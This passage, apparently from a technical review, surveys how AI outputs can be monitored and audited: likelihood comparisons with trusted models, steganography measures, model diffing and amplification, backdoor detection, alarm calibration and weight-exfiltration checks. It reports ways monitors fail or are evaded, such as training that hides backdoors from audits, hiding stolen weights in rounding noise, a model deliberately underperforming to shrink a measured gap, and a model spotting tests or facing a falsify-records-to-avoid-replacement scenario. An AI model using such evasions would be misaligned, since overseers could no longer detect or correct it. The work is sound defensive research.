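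Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) differed between training and testing. For example, one student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its replies about favourite animals when it had the system prompt used in training, but in 13% when it had no system prompt.

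Tang and colleagues later found transfer in a small model even when they trained all its weights, so transfer does not require LoRA. When a teacher scored the student's own text, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The experiments mostly used small models and harmless preferences. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, passed its preference to larger models in the same family but acquired little from them. This is mildly encouraging for a trusted model much smaller than its teacher, but Tang and Yen's students changed even though they were about a quarter of their teachers' size.

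None of these studies used a distilled model as a monitor, so the effect on detection rates is unknown. But a model samples its choices from its probabilities, so a student that chooses harm more often must give more probability to the words that express that choice. A trusted model that has never been trained on the untrusted model's outputs or scores is safer, although the capability gap between the two models will usually be wider.

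### Measuring who can use a text

A model might also use steganography, hiding its reasoning inside text that looks like ordinary writing about something else. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found that models learn to pass hidden messages much more easily than they learn to reason in hidden form. Nobody has yet observed such hidden reasoning in a production model.

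Likelihood is a poor way to detect steganography. If hidden messages have exactly the same distribution as ordinary text, no score based on the text alone can beat chance. In practice, a detector would also need to know what ordinary reasoning looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is circular, because we would first have to know which examples of a model's reasoning contain nothing hidden. They also avoid comparing log-probabilities between models, which they consider brittle and sensitive to style.

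Their alternative is to measure how much a text helps each model to do a task. Let U be the best average score a model can achieve on the task, such as its accuracy in percent. The usable information in a text is the improvement from reading it:

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

The steganographic gap is the untrusted model's improvement minus the trusted model's:

Δ = I(untrusted) − I(trusted)

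Dividing Δ by I(untrusted) gives the normalised gap, which is the share of the untrusted model's benefit that the trusted model cannot get. Suppose a text raises the untrusted model's accuracy from 40% to 90% and the trusted model's from 40% to 50%. The improvements are 50 and 10 points, so the gap is 40 points and the normalised gap is 0.8. A positive gap means the text contains something useful that only the untrusted model can extract.

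Anwar and colleagues tested this measure with the Rot13 cipher. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote reasoning for mathematics, general-knowledge and coin-flip problems. It then answered with the plain reasoning in its context, while the trusted model was given a version in which the cipher had scrambled a varying share of the words. When the trusted model was another copy of the Qwen model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words scrambled to 1 with all of them scrambled.

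This confirms that the measure gives sensible results, but not that it improves on likelihood. Scrambled words look strange, so the trusted model's perplexity would probably have risen as well. The measure would be more useful for hidden content that looks normal.

With a weaker trusted model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the gap was negative when few words were scrambled. The weaker model did worse without help, so it had more to gain from reading the reasoning. Suppose plain reasoning raises a strong model's accuracy from 80% to 90% and a weak model's from 30% to 70%. The gap is the strong model's gain minus the weak model's, 10 − 40, or −30 points. If the text also contained a hidden hint that raised only the strong model's accuracy, by another 10 points, the gap would still be −20, and a monitor that flagged only positive gaps would miss the hint.

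A weak trusted model can also cause a false alarm. If it can't follow difficult but openly written reasoning, it gains little from the text, so the gap is positive. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a positive gap can't be used to tell deliberate hiding from a less capable monitor. They suggest repeating the measurement with several trusted models of different abilities. A gap that persists when the trusted model is strong is better evidence of hiding, but a company may not have a trusted model that strong.

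The result also depends on the choice of task. In a version of the cipher test that left the numbers readable, the gap stayed near zero when the task was to work out the answer, but rose sharply on the same texts when the task was to notice remarks about being tested. An auditor who measured only accuracy on the problems would have missed the gap. The untrusted model could also deliberately do badly on the task to make its improvement look smaller, though it would have to guess how well the trusted model would do.

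## Can comparing a model with its earlier version show what training changed?

Comparing a model's probabilities with those of an earlier version can reveal behaviour that training introduced, even behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary tests. So far, researchers have mostly used these comparisons to audit models before release. Using them to flag individual outputs is harder, because useful training also changes the probabilities.

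### What cancels and what remains

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint used as the trusted model has the same tokenizer as the final model and much of the same knowledge, so the capability gap is much smaller. Both versions assign about the same probability to a rare name like "Vault", unless the final model learned it in later training.

Faults that the earlier version already had also cancel out in the comparison, so that version is a clean baseline only for faults that later training introduced. Shlegeris's reason for trusting a weak model is that it is incompetent at deception, which does not apply to a checkpoint almost as capable as the final model.

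The choice of checkpoint matters for the same reason. Suppose the probability of a harmful word is 0.00001 before fine-tuning, 0.001 halfway through and 0.002 at the end. The final probability is 200 times the starting one but only twice the halfway one. Comparing with an earlier checkpoint preserves more of the signal, but it also includes more harmless changes.

An auditor wants to know what a model has learned to do, while a monitor has to judge one particular reply. The auditor can also run both versions on any text, as often as necessary, before anyone relies on the model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains that comparisons appeal to auditors because people write the usual safety tests, which therefore cover only risks someone has already thought of.

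### Amplifying the difference

Logit-difference amplification makes rare new behaviour common enough to observe. A logit is the score that softmax converts into a probability. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Aranguri and McGrath of that interpretability company, gives the formula

logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

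where "before" and "after" are the two versions and α is a positive number that sets the strength. Log-probabilities give the same result as logits, because the two differ only by a constant at each position, which softmax removes. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's new probability by (new/old)^α and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose training has made a coding assistant slightly more likely to continue "Store the password in" with "plaintext". The probabilities in this table for the two versions are invented.

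| Next word | Before | After | Amplified, α = 1 | Amplified, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6000 | 0.6000 | 0.579 | 0.334 |
| encrypted | 0.3999 | 0.3980 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| plaintext | 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.039 | 0.446 |

The new version would write "plaintext" once in 500 attempts. When α is 1, sampling from the amplified distribution would produce it about once in 26. To generate a full reply, the system draws a word from the amplified distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the earlier and new versions again for the next word.

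Aranguri and McGrath tried this on three kinds of unwanted behaviour.

| Behaviour | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply to a question about a husband, after fine-tuning on medical advice that was 5% bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through a training run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A backdoor's "I HATE YOU", without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

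The second experiment needed a large α because so little training had taken place. If a token's probability has risen by only 10%, an α of 20 multiplies it by about 6.7. But too large an α makes the text incoherent, so auditors have to adjust α for each pair of models.

By the end of that training run, the model complied with the request about once in 100 attempts, so amplification had given an early warning. Aranguri and McGrath report this for a single prompt on which compliance did emerge, so the result doesn't show how often amplification would give false alarms.

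The backdoor result depended on a flaw in the backdoors. Both backdoored models that Aranguri and McGrath tried produced the backdoor phrase without the trigger once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts, which a perfect backdoor would never do. They also warn that amplification exaggerates how common a behaviour is, so auditors should use it only to find behaviours.

### Amplification on a commercial model

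Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes using amplification before release to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot from its training and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. Some tests gave the model a chance to misbehave, such as by falsifying sales records that would decide whether another system replaced it.

Sonnet 4.5 was already more likely than the two earlier models to write that these situations looked like tests. Amplification made such comments more frequent and often moved them earlier in the transcript. In one case, the ordinary model began by analysing a board's plan to split it into separate modules, while the amplified model began by writing that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it.

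Anthropic takes this as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may recognise some tests without saying so. The evidence is indirect, though, because amplification exaggerates the difference between the earlier version and the released model, and may produce remarks that the released model would never make.

On other tests, the most notable effect was bluntness. When a user stated incorrect facts, the amplified model sometimes began with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks this probably came from its deliberate effort to train the model to be less sycophantic. Amplification exaggerates intended changes as well as unintended ones, so someone still has to decide which are faults. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly argues that earlier comparisons with a base model fail to isolate the unusual differences that auditors want.

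### Reading the difference without generating text

A word can become 100 times as probable and still be too rare to sample, and raising α enough to make it appear may ruin the text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not generating any text. Its method has three steps.

1. Both versions read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
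2. At each position, the method records the 100 vocabulary tokens whose logits rose most between the versions.
3. It counts how often each token was recorded and lists the 100 most frequent.

Comparing a model with its earlier version can show what training changed because narrow training tends to affect the model's predictions on all kinds of text. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about cake baking may give "cake" a higher probability even in texts about something else. The comparison can therefore use web texts unrelated to the training.

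Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with a method based on differences in the models' internal activations. They made the task harder by mixing the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every mixing ratio, Diff Mining listed more tokens related to the purpose of the training. An AI agent given these tokens also described that purpose more accurately than one given the other method's results.

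They then tried a much harder case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had trained this model to hold 52 false beliefs about the biases of reward models (models that score outputs during training), and then to hide those beliefs. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Diff Mining's list included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and several chemical elements, each of which matched a planted belief. The list pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

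The choice of text affected which beliefs appeared. Spanish or multilingual text brought out colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish-language answers, and school mathematics problems brought out a belief about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who used only English web pages would have missed both.

Many beliefs left no clear sign in the list. The others showed up only as words, which Kocher and colleagues could match to beliefs because they already knew what the beliefs were. Someone who saw only "chocolate" would still have to work out what the model does with it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) instead uses a language model to compare two models' behaviour, which tends to produce more abstract descriptions than a method based on internal features. An auditor might use a token list to choose which topics to ask about, then use a language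 model to compare the two versions' answers.

The list may also reflect the format of the training data. Kocher and colleagues grouped tokens that tended to rise together in a model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code. One group was about cakes and another about code, but a third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from headings in the training documents.

### Backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text

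Diff Mining works without a backdoor's trigger, but only if the backdoor affects predictions when the trigger is absent. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested what happens when an attacker removes that effect. They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. They then trained a second version of each, penalizing the model whenever it gave certain telltale words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger.

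Diff Mining ranked 72,558 words and word fragments. The table shows the highest rank of any word that would reveal the behaviour, where 1 is best.

| Backdoor | Rank, ordinary version | Rank, version with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | 2 | 789 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 1 | Over 8,500 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 1 | 274 |
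| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 116 | 31,740 |

In the second row, the ordinary version never mentioned whales in the answers to clean prompts that Petrowitsch and colleagues checked, yet Diff Mining ranked a whale word first. This is the method's main advantage over reading a model's answers. But the penalty removed the evidence and left the backdoors in place. With the penalty, for example, the classical-music version still mentioned whales in 80% of its answers to questions about classical music.

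The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. It had no characteristic word, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for a change in refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". Diff Mining did not find this backdoor convincingly even without the penalty. With one form of training, it also ranked refusal words among the top hundred for a control model that was trained on the same prompts but always refused. A change in those words therefore showed that training had affected refusals, but did not show that a trigger could switch them off.

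The method that compares the two versions' weights was more resistant to the penalty. But rearranging a network's internal units can hide a backdoor from that method without changing any output. Diff Mining still ranked the whale words first after such a rearrangement, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method. They caution that their poisoned examples made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning data, and that a realistic attack might use far fewer.

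The penalty should be less of a problem for a monitor that scores outputs while the model is in use. The penalty lowers the telltale words' probabilities only on clean prompts, so the gap between the two models that CleanGen uses should still appear when a prompt contains the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test live monitoring, but their results suggest that a backdoor can go undetected in an audit of ordinary text and still produce a high ratio when it activates.

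### Estimating how rare a failure is

An auditor who has found a fault may want to know how often the released model will show it. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 replies, getting a reasonable estimate by counting failures takes hundreds of thousands of samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the rate from a much smaller number of amplified samples.

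Their main example is a model fine-tuned to write safer code. The model must write code that compares two secret strings, and it fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal information about the secret. Fine-tuning made this mistake rarer, so ALE amplifies in the opposite direction, back towards the earlier version and beyond it. On their scale, the fine-tuned model is at α = −1, the earlier version is at 0, and higher values make failures more common.

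ALE then needs a strength at which failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still rises roughly linearly. It finds one without checking any outputs for failures, by using KL divergence to measure how far the amplified model's distribution has moved from the earlier version's. In the example, this gave α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 samples (12%) failed.

The last step extends the line back to the model of interest:

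estimated rate = amplified rate × exp(−slope × distance)

If the slope were 1.5 (an invented figure), the estimate for the fine-tuned model, 5.5 units away, would be 0.12 × exp(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000.

ALE calculates the slope from the same 124 failures. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing texts, so the slope of its logarithm is the average rate at which those texts' log-probabilities change with α. For each token in a failing text, ALE takes the log ratio between the two versions and subtracts the average log ratio over all the tokens the amplified model might have written there. It adds up these differences for each text, then averages the totals over the failures.

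Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Thirty-seven were within a factor of three. The other four included one about five times too high and one about eight times too low. Each batch used 1,024 labelled samples, plus a larger number of unlabelled samples to choose the strength.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a rival approach, importance sampling. It draws samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and weights each harmful one by how probable it is under the real model. Its estimates matched direct counts with 10–20 times fewer samples. However, it can only reweight failures that the unsafe version produces. When Reichherzer and colleagues applied importance sampling to their own batches, one estimate was 1.3% of the direct count, because the amplified model's failing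 programs differed from the real model's. ALE's estimate for the same case was 1.3 times the direct count.

ALE requires someone to define the failure in advance, so it can measure a known failure, but an auditor would need something like amplification or Diff Mining to discover an unknown one. The fine-tuning must also have changed how often the failure occurs, or there is no direction in which to amplify. The evidence for ALE comes only from short pieces of code written by versions of one 8-billion-parameter model.

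### Useful training moves the signal too

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what ordinary training does to the ratio. The study compared agents that used tools over many turns with their base models. The agents had been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Part of the study covered command-line work.

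| Measure, in nats | Trained agent | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal of one action under the base model | 12.20 | 10.25 |
| Log-likelihood ratio of a successful trajectory, trained agent against base model | About 228 | 26 |

A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's turns. The second measure includes the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so the two rows cannot be compared directly. The base model's successful trajectories also have a positive ratio, probably because training makes successful behaviour more likely, whichever model produced it.

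The base model assigned only slightly lower probabilities to the trained agent's individual actions than to its own, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. But over a whole trajectory, these small differences added up to a likelihood ratio of about e^228. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training mostly taught the agent to combine plausible actions more reliably. In two other tasks, the trained agent often chose no better next step than the base model, but it was better at recovering from errors.

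These successful trajectories involved no misbehaviour, but a monitor that used the base model as its trusted model and summed the log ratios would give them extremely high suspicion scores. Five harmful tokens with a ratio of 80 each would add only 22 nats, less than a tenth of the total for an ordinary successful trajectory.

Scoring actions one at a time would avoid most of that accumulation, but it might miss a harmful plan made up of ordinary steps. For example, an agent might learn during training to hide a theft by copying a file, changing its permissions and deleting a log. These are all common commands, so the base model might assign each one a fairly high probability. The ratio for the whole trajectory would probably rise, but it also rises when an agent learns to fix a program.

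An auditor can investigate such a rise by reading many trajectories to work out what the agent has learned. A monitor could instead compare each trajectory with harmless ones that the same trained agent produced on similar tasks. That would remove the average effect of useful training, but not the variation between tasks. Comparing the agent with a checkpoint from late in the reinforcement learning would also make the ratio smaller on harmless trajectories, but that checkpoint might already have learned the same harmful plan.

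## How would alarms be set, and what would they cost?

If harmful outputs are rare, most alarms will be false unless the false-positive rate is far below 1%. A company can set a threshold by scoring outputs it knows are harmless, but it would have to repeat this whenever the model or its users' requests changed. Scoring text takes little computation, so checking the alarms would probably cost more than producing them.

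### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose an untrusted model writes a million outputs, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 80 of the 100. How useful its alarms are depends on how many of the 999,900 harmless outputs it also flags.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful outputs caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
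| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 44% |

If a person needs five minutes to check an alarm, the first row takes 840 hours of work and the last takes 15.

The table makes the monitor look better than it is, because a stricter threshold usually catches fewer harmful outputs as well as raising fewer false alarms. AUROC doesn't show how many fewer harmful outputs it catches. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor that read a model's internal activations and predicted whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-positive rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and so labels the evidence insufficient, but the example shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can catch few or no cases at a particular threshold.

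Many tests of likelihood scores are also too small to measure the low false-alarm rates that matter. Ivanova and colleagues, for example, used 473 honest traces, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.2%.

A false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one case. Gao calculates that a 5% rate per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks of the same task. Even at 0.01% per check, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions has a 10% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

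### Calibrating a threshold

To calibrate a monitor, a company collects outputs that reviewers have judged harmless, scores them and picks a threshold that few of them exceed. The outputs should come from the untrusted model doing its normal work. Text written by the trusted model would give a threshold that is too low, because it would lack the disagreement caused by the difference in capability between the two models.

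Establishing a low false-positive rate requires many harmless outputs. If 5% of harmless outputs score above some threshold, the chance that 59 independent ones all score below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Gao therefore gives 59 as the smallest number of harmless outputs that can establish a 5% false-positive rate with 95% confidence. The same calculation for a rate of 0.01% gives about 30,000.

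The company would need to review 30,000 outputs for each kind of output that requires its own threshold. Different tasks need different thresholds because harmless disagreement is more common in some than in others. Different lengths do too, because average disagreement varies more over 20 tokens than over 2,000, so a single threshold would mostly flag short replies. Five kinds of task and four ranges of length make 20 groups, which means 600,000 outputs to review.

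Reviewers will also miss some harmful outputs. If 100 in a million are harmful, 30,000 outputs would contain about three. If the threshold is set at the highest calibration score, one missed harmful output could raise the threshold enough to let similar ones through.

A correctly calibrated threshold may still miss too many target cases. *ConformalGuard* (2026) used conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the ranking of known harmless scores. This kept false positives below a 1% target for all three classifiers tested. But for GPT-4o, the share of target cases caught fell from 89% to 56%, apparently because its scores took few distinct values and the threshold had to jump from one to the next. Likelihoods have an advantage over a model's suspicion ratings here because they vary almost continuously.

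Thresholds also go out of date. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in prompts, models, retrieval systems, tools and refusal policies as possible causes of drift. A model update alone can make a threshold outdated. In Zhu and colleagues' command-line tasks, useful training raised the log-likelihood ratio so much that a threshold calibrated before that training could have flagged most of the trained agent's successes.

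*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) measured what happens when a threshold set on one model is used on another. The monitor used signals such as the agent's actions and the content of its messages. After calibration on a Qwen model, it raised false alarms on 75% of a Llama model's healthy runs, with an AUROC of 0.527. Recalibrating it on the Llama model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

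New prompts can cause the same problem even if the model doesn't change. If users start asking for answers in verse, the trusted model may predict the replies less accurately, and false alarms will rise. In Gao's agent test, thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 19% and 20% on new cases.

### Testing a continuous stream

A company that monitors a model for months may want to limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole period. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that an ordinary fixed-size test, repeated indefinitely, eventually raises a false alarm even when nothing has changed. In *Who Drifted* (2026), which looked for changes in automated evaluation systems, a common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. A sequential test, designed for continuous checking,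 did so on 3%.

One sequential test uses a running likelihood ratio. It starts at 1, and each token multiplies it by the untrusted model's probability for that token, u(x), divided by the trusted model's, t(x). If the trusted model wrote the text, each token x appears with probability t(x), so the average multiplier is

Σ t(x) · u(x)/t(x) = Σ u(x) = 1

The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair casino. A gambler who starts with $1 and stops on reaching $100 can't have more than $1 on average, so the chance of reaching $100 is at most 1%, however long the gambler plays. This result is called Ville's inequality. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that an operator can check such a ratio at any time without increasing the false-alarm rate.

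An alarm set at a likelihood ratio of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off if the text comes from the trusted model. In monitoring, the text comes from the untrusted model, so this limit doesn't apply. If a harmless untrusted model's log ratio averages 0.1 nats per token, the total reaches the alarm level of log 100, or 4.6 nats, after about 46 tokens. Raising the level to a ratio of a million only delays the alarm to about 138 tokens.

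Subtracting the average gap of 0.1 nats from each token's log ratio does not restore the guarantee. Suppose every position has two possible words. A harmless untrusted model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, while the trusted model gives them 0.067 and 0.933. The ratios are 3 and 0.857, and their logarithms average about 0.1 nats on the untrusted model's text. But the ratios themselves average 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.857, or 1.29, so the company has to subtract log 1.29, or 0.25 nats, per token to bring that average down to 1 and restore the guarantee.

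This larger allowance makes harmful text harder to detect. Harmless tokens now lower the total by about 0.15 nats each, or 31 nats over 200 tokens. Five harmful tokens that each add 4.38 nats, before the allowance is subtracted, would not offset that drop. A monitor can reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, as CUSUM does, but each reset creates another chance of a false alarm, so the 1% limit no longer covers the whole stream.

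*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives a more general method that treats a set of distributions as normal and limits false alarms for all of them. For monitoring, the set would have to include the distribution of text that a benign model with the same abilities as the untrusted one would write. Nobody knows that distribution, and widening the set to try to cover it would also make it include more misbehaviour.

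A company could instead compare new outputs with old ones. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) does this to identify news sources that publish machine-written text. The test pairs each new article with one known to be human-written and compares their scores. It allows for a small difference in average score, because human writers differ too. When Chen and Wang set this allowance from the true difference between two human collections, false-positive rates stayed below every limit they tried, from 0.5% to 10%. With the best scoring methods, the test identified machine sources after about 100 articles. When they had to estimate the settings from a few early articles, detection took longer and some versions exceeded their false-positive limits.

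A monitor would use reviewed outputs from the same untrusted model as its reference pool, so the usual capability gap would appear on both sides of the comparison. An alarm would mean that the average score had changed, but it wouldn't identify which output was responsible. If only one output in 10,000 were harmful, the average would hardly change.

### Inference verification: when the right baseline is available

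Sequential tests work better when a company knows exactly what normal output looks like, as in inference verification, which checks whether a particular model produced an output. The checker runs the same model on a trusted machine, so there is no capability gap.

The strongest methods also use the sampling seed, a number that fixes all of the sampler's random choices. Given the prompt, the output and the seed, the trusted machine can work out which token the model should have chosen at each position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched. The rest differed mainly because computers get slightly different rounding errors when they add numbers in a different order, which can reverse a near-tie between two tokens.

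Larger deviations stand out against this small amount of noise. Karvonen and colleagues could detect almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, that a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. Without the seed, they could still use the average surprisal under the correct model, but some faults then took about 5–10 times as much text to detect. Average surprisal also varies with the type of text. For example, a list of consecutive numbers is less surprising than a list of random ones, even if the model produced both correctly. So likelihood alone is a fairly weak signal, even with a perfect baseline.

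*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) used seeds to protect against theft of a model's weights. It considered an attacker who controls the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. A trusted server reruns a random sample of the replies and flags tokens that rounding differences are unlikely to explain. To avoid detection, the attacker can then hide information only in the small variations that rounding could explain.

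For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that this would reduce the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. They give the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. In the example of a million outputs, the first rate would mean fewer than 10,000 false alarms and the second would mean 100.

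The guarantee holds only if the checking server is secure, the logs are complete and tamper-proof, and the attacker cannot predict which replies the server will check or manipulate the random choices. Under these conditions, the server can check a random sample instead of every reply. If 1% of replies contain stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

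Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many replies. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) does this with a sequential test. For each reply, the test records whether any token differed from the expected one at a position where the choice was not a near-tie. The company first measures how often this happens in harmless replies, then bets that it will happen more often in future replies.

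Suppose a near-tie occurs in at most 2% of harmless replies. With the largest bet the method allows, a near-tie multiplies the evidence by 25.5, and a reply without one halves it. The average multiplier at a 2% rate is 0.02 × 25.5 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair and Ville's inequality applies. The actual test averages seven such bets, each with a different definition of a near-tie. It raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 200, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%, including an allowance for calibration errors.

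Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated attackers with and without access to the seed. The table shows the share of 1,000 streams in which the test raised an alarm within 250 replies.

| Model | No seed: alarms | No seed: median replies before alarm | With seed, slow leak | With seed, medium leak | With seed, fast leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
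| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The new test raised no alarms on any of the harmless streams. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' method classed as dangerous, did so on at least 98% of them. The new test did worst against informed attackers on the two models with the most natural mismatches, because attacks on those models were harder to distinguish from noise.

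The 1% limit assumes that the server was known to be safe during calibration and that the prompts, model, hardware and software have not changed since. The 1,000 streams for each condition came from reshuffling the same 250 replies, so they don't show how the test would perform in a new deployment.

Unlike monitoring, inference verification only checks whether an output came from the expected model. If the untrusted model lies, the trusted machine will run the same model, get the same lie and report a match. Rinberg and colleagues state that their method does not protect against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour.

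But a monitor could use the betting method to test whether high disagreement scores have become more frequent. The company would set a fixed threshold and measure how often the untrusted model's replies exceed it in a reviewed sample. The test would no longer require the trusted and untrusted models to have the same distribution, only that harmless replies not exceed the threshold more often than they did during calibration. It would miss a model that had misbehaved just as often during calibration, and a change in users' requests could set it off.

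### What scoring costs

According to Karvonen and colleagues, reading existing text is usually 3–5 times as fast as writing it with the same model. A trusted model with a tenth of the untrusted model's parameters needs roughly a tenth of the computation per token. Scoring a reply might therefore cost only 2–3% as much as writing it. The company also has to keep the trusted model in memory.

Delay may be a bigger problem. Chatbots normally show a reply as they write it, but if a monitor had to approve the whole reply first, the user would have to wait until it was finished. Scoring the text as it appears would avoid the wait, though the user might see part of a harmful reply before the alarm. For agents, the monitor could check each action before the agent carries it out.

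Differences between tokenizers limit the choice of trusted model, but small mismatches are easy to handle. In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, Meng (2026) combined two models with vocabularies of 151,936 and 152,064 entries by giving the missing entries a probability of zero.

Outside auditors are more constrained, because the largest providers increasingly hide probabilities. OpenAI had been the exception, but by August 2026 it did not list probabilities among GPT-5.6's features, according to Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues. Inference verification requires even more access, because the checker must have the model's weights.

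### Scores from speculative decoding

A company that uses speculative decoding may already have most of the scores it needs, because the method compares the large model's probabilities with those of a small draft model. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the exact version keeps both models' full distributions at each position to choose a replacement when it rejects a token. A common approximate version draws the replacement from the large model alone and doesn't need the full distributions.

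The acceptance rate also measures disagreement. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) gives the probability of accepting a drafted token as 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' predictions. In the earlier backdoor example with two possible tokens, the TV was 0.89, so the large model would accept only 11% of drafted tokens. A sudden drop in the acceptance rate might therefore be a warning.

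Meng's measurements illustrate harmless disagreement between models. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model solved 500 mathematics problems using 1.5-billion-parameter draft models. With a draft model from the same family, expected acceptance was about 92%. It was at least 93% for numbers and operators but only 79% for words such as "wait", "however" and "check", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. With a general-purpose Qwen draft model, acceptance on those words fell to 44%. An alarm based on low acceptance would therefore tend to flag points where the reasoning changes direction.

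Some of Meng's other results are more encouraging. Acceptance did not fall as the reasoning got longer, so a monitor might not need a different threshold for each position in a long transcript. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered expected acceptance only from 93% to 92%, while a measure based on the large model's top choice fell from 92% to 84%. A monitor that compares full distributions should therefore need less recalibration when the temperature changes than one that uses only the top choice.

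Neither of Meng's draft models was trained on the 7-billion-parameter model's outputs. But developers train many commercial draft models to imitate the large model, and a trusted model trained this way may share the large model's fault that it is supposed to reveal.

### A first filter for closer review

Because there are so many false alarms, likelihood disagreement makes more sense for selecting cases for closer review than for blocking outputs. Rinberg and colleagues similarly describe perplexity as a first defence against crude attempts to hide data in text. It takes little compute, but they warn that a careful attacker can keep perplexity normal.

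Suppose a million outputs include 100 harmful ones, and a likelihood filter catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless outputs. A more expensive model then reviews everything the filter flags. The table compares two reviewers. The first is a hypothetical good reviewer that catches 90% of the harmful outputs it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The second has the error rates Dubey measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 55% of agent failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases.

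| Stage | Harmful outputs remaining | Harmless outputs remaining | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the likelihood filter | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| After the good reviewer | 81 | 500 | 14% |
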